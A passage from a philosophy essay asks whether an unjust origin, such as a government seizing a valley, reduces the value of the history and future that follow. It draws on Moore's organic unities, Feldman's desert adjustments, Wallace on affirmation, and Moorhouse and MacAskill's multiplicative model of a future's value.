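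This makes the visitor's first doubt more precise, but it also counts against the other country. Buying a valley from willing farmers doesn't give a government the right to rule their grandchildren, and hardly anyone has consented to the state they were born in. If consent is the test, both governments fail it for most of their citizens. Both would pass a weaker test that Waldron proposed in reply to Simmons, described in Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*. Under that test, a state can bind even people who disagree if it administers justice effectively and some kind of majority accepts it.

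An unjust origin makes more difference when a state has annexed a people. Li (2024), in *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, worries that a state could "whitewash" a conquest by governing the conquered well. Compensation doesn't solve the problem if the state alone decides how much is enough, because compensation, like an apology, needs the victims' acceptance. Li therefore wants a state's justification to depend partly on whether the annexed people actually accept its rule.

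Li also thinks one generation's acceptance may not bind the next, so a state that once annexed land can never be sure the grievance won't return. That would be a reason to keep asking people whether they accept the state. But as long as they freely accept it, nothing seems to be missing from its relationship with them. If the visitor still thinks less of the country, her objection must be about the value of its history.

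### Wholes and their parts

The question is then whether the seizure reduces the value of what came afterwards.

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks a similar question about a person's life. The simplest answer is that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. On the same view, a history's value would be the sum of the values of its years, and the seizure would count only in the years when people suffered from it.

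The philosopher G. E. Moore thought this could be a mistake. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes "organic". For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little or no value, and that merely being conscious of something may have little value too, but that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value. He also held that two bad things can form a whole much worse than the sum of the two.

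So a crime and the prosperity built on it might together be worth less than the sum of their separate values. If the seizure is worth −10 and the centuries after it are worth 1,000, the whole history might be worth 900 rather than 990. But Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. On his view, an unjust origin can lower the value of the history that contains both it and year sixty, but it can't make year sixty itself any less good.

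An unjust origin might also raise the value of the whole history. Moore thought it possible, though more doubtful, that adding something bad could improve a good whole. A history in which a country commits a crime, admits it and makes amends might be worth more than its parts suggest. Many people would rather have a life that starts badly and ends well than one with the same days in reverse order. If histories are like lives, the beginning is the best place for the bad part. Some philosophers reject organic unities altogether, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle. Moore shows at most that an unjust origin could make the whole history less good.

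Fred Feldman's work suggests a way for year sixty itself to be less good. In *Adjusting Utility for Justice* (1995), he was answering the complaint that theories which rank outcomes by total welfare ignore justice. He proposed that a pleasure is worth more if the person deserves it and less if they don't, and that people who have received less than their share deserve more. The adjustments might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

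| Person | Welfare | Value after adjusting for desert |
|---|---|---|
| A minister who ordered the seizure | 10 | 4 |
| Rosa, before anyone pays her | 10 | 14 |
| The minister's grandchild | 10 | 10 |

The grandchild has wronged nobody, so there is no reason to discount her welfare. Rosa's welfare needs no adjustment either once she has received everything due to her. Only the minister's welfare is still worth less than it would be in the other country, and that difference ends when he dies. It could last for centuries if he lives that long, but a few discounted lives would hardly affect the value of a country of millions. So desert doesn't explain why a whole society should be worth less after it has repaired the wrong and the wrongdoers have died.

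### Being glad of what a wrong made possible

Nadia may find it harder than the visitor to say that the seizure made history worse, because she wouldn't exist without it. R. Jay Wallace discusses this kind of problem in *The View from Here* (2013). One of his examples, taken from Parfit, is a girl who decides to have a baby while she is far too young. It is a bad decision, but years later she loves her child and can't wish, all things considered, that she had waited, because this child would never have been born if she had.

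Wallace argues that people who affirm their lives in this way are also committed to affirming whatever their lives depended on, including things they ought to regret. He thinks many comfortable people are in this position, because what they value most depends on unjust inequalities. He concludes that such lives may not deserve the wholehearted affirmation that people can't help giving them.

Nadia could reject the first step. A lottery winner can be glad she won and still think it would have been better if someone poorer had. Nadia might likewise be glad to be alive and think, without contradiction, that history would have been better if the soldiers had never come and someone else had been born.

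Even if Wallace is right, his argument is about what attitude Nadia can take to her life. It doesn't show that her life, or her country, is worth less than it would be with a better past. People in the other country face the same predicament. They also owe their existence to terrible wrongs, because wars, famines and expulsions have changed who met whom almost everywhere.

### Three ways to count an injustice

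The visitor could put her view into numbers by subtracting something for the seizure, multiplying the value of the future by a fraction, or letting the seizure veto the future altogether. The results depend on how good the future would otherwise be:

| Rule | A future otherwise worth 1,000 | A future otherwise worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 | 990 | 999,990 |
| Multiply by 0.9 | 900 | 900,000 |
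| Veto | 0 | 0 |

Under subtraction, the seizure is a loss of fixed size, which can include more than suffering. If a flood that drove the same people from their homes would subtract 6 from the total, the seizure might subtract 10, with the extra 4 reflecting that somebody did this to them. Later repairs can add to the total without removing the original loss.

Under multiplication, the loss grows in proportion to the future's value. If the seizure lowers the value of a future worth 1,000 by 100, it lowers the value of a future worth 1,000,000 by 100,000. But it is hard to see why what happened in one valley should become a thousand times worse because people settle other stars a thousand years later. One could reply that the seizure lowers only the value of the country's own future. Then the size of the loss would depend on where the country's boundaries were drawn, and uniting two countries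 could make an old crime worse.

Multiplication also gives the wrong result when the future is bad. If a future full of misery is worth −1,000, multiplying by 0.9 gives −900, which implies that the seizure made the future better. A defender could use a different rule for negative values, but would then need to explain why an injustice should affect bad futures differently.

Injustices that have already happened don't change which future is best, even if each one multiplies the value of the future by 0.9. Every future that people can still reach has the same past, so these injustices reduce the value of all of them in the same proportion. This weakens another objection, that so many reductions would leave the future with almost no value. History already contains far more than a hundred injustices as grave as the seizure, and a hundred would reduce the value of a future from 1,000 to less than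 0.03.

The choice between subtracting and multiplying matters when avoiding an injustice would make the future less valuable. Suppose the government could buy the valley fairly, but the negotiations would slow the country down and reduce the value of the future from 1,000 to 980. The history with the seizure is better than this if we subtract, at 990, but much worse if we multiply, at 900. Sending in the soldiers could still be wrong even if it led to the better history.

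We can use Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill's way of measuring a future's value to help test such numbers. They compare the future with gambles between the best feasible future and extinction, whose value they set at zero. If people should regard a future as exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, its value is 0.9 of the best future's.

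The same test can measure how much the seizure detracts from an otherwise excellent future. If it multiplies the future's value by 0.9, it would be worth accepting a risk of extinction of up to 10 per cent to have a history without the seizure. If it subtracts 10 from a value of 1,000, the limit is 1 per cent, and if it subtracts 10 from 1,000,000, the limit is 1 in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such comparisons concern what to hope for, and that it might still be wrong to take the gamble on other people's behalf.

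Few people would think that keeping one valley's history free of injustice is worth a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Even a 1 per cent chance seems too high, which suggests that 10 is too large a deduction from a future worth only 1,000. Avoiding a far greater crime, such as enslaving half of humanity for a century, might justify a much higher risk, but subtraction can allow for that with a larger deduction.

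### Value as a product of many factors

Multiplication looks more plausible when the factors are things the future contains. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the future's value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They compare this with a person's wellbeing, which severe depression may greatly reduce even if the person has good work, friends and money.

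In their simple model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures have a product below 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. One low factor can ruin a future that does well on average. In one of their examples, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

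If this model included a just history as another factor, an unjust origin could greatly reduce the value of everything that followed. MacAskill sets aside whether a great future must come about by a just or legitimate process. But a just history would be a strange addition to the model, because happiness and autonomy are features of the lives people will lead, whereas two countries with different histories could contain exactly the same lives.

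The model does show that an unrepaired injustice can do enormous damage. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on each of five factors, which gives it a value of about 0.59. If a coup leaves behind rulers whom nobody can remove, lowering the autonomy score to 0.3, the value falls by two-thirds, to about 0.20. But this loss occurs because the rulers are still in power, and the score could rise again if people regained control.

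### Letting an injustice veto the future

Some people will reject all these calculations. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would agree to build a world of perfect happiness if it required torturing one small child. His brother says no. Someone who shares that reaction might conclude that a grave injustice deprives a future of all its value, however well people live in it. The argument would be:

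1. A future has no value if its history contains a grave injustice.
2. Every future that people can still reach has the actual past as part of its history.
3. The actual past contains conquest and slavery.
4. So no future that people can still reach has any value.

The third step isn't in doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and other great wrongs. Waldron remarks that "we are all the descendants of settlers". The first step must therefore be wrong, unless a peaceful and happy world is no better than extinction.

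The veto also fails to discourage new injustices. If every future is already worth nothing, the ministers can't make the future worse by clearing the valley. Li sees a related problem with a strict rule that no state can ever justify ruling land it has annexed. Under that rule, much of the world's territory would be open to dispute.

A more careful version might apply the veto only to grave, avoidable injustices committed after the start of 2027. Earlier injustices would then no longer rule out every future, and the ministers would have a reason not to send in the soldiers.

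But the date is arbitrary, and the veto would probably soon stop being useful. If there were only a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody somewhere committed such an injustice, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years would be about 8 per cent. The real annual risk is surely much higher. After the first violation, every future would again be worth nothing, and the rule would give nobody a reason to prevent the next one.

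Moving the date forward each year doesn't help, because the seizure would then count while the ministers were planning it and stop counting soon after they finished. That would be more generous to them than Waldron's thesis, which at least requires circumstances to change.

The veto makes more sense as a rule about what people may do. Ivan asks whether his brother would agree to build the happy world on that condition, and someone can refuse without thinking that its inhabitants' lives would be worthless. A rule against committing grave injustices for the sake of a better future applies to each new decision, whatever has happened before. Someone who accepts it could condemn the ministers completely and still think that their grandchildren live in a good country.

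Someone would still have to decide which injustices are avoidable, and a group that seized control of AI to prevent human extinction would be judging whether its own seizure was avoidable.

We also have a practical reason to distrust plans to reach a good future by force. Moorhouse and MacAskill briefly consider whether people with the right moral views might impose them on everyone else. They see no reason to expect such people to be more likely to win a fight, and think that without trade and compromise the future's value would probably be low. If twenty equally strong groups fought for control and only one had the right values, that group would have a 5 per cent chance of winning, and each of the other nineteen might be just as sure that its own values were right.
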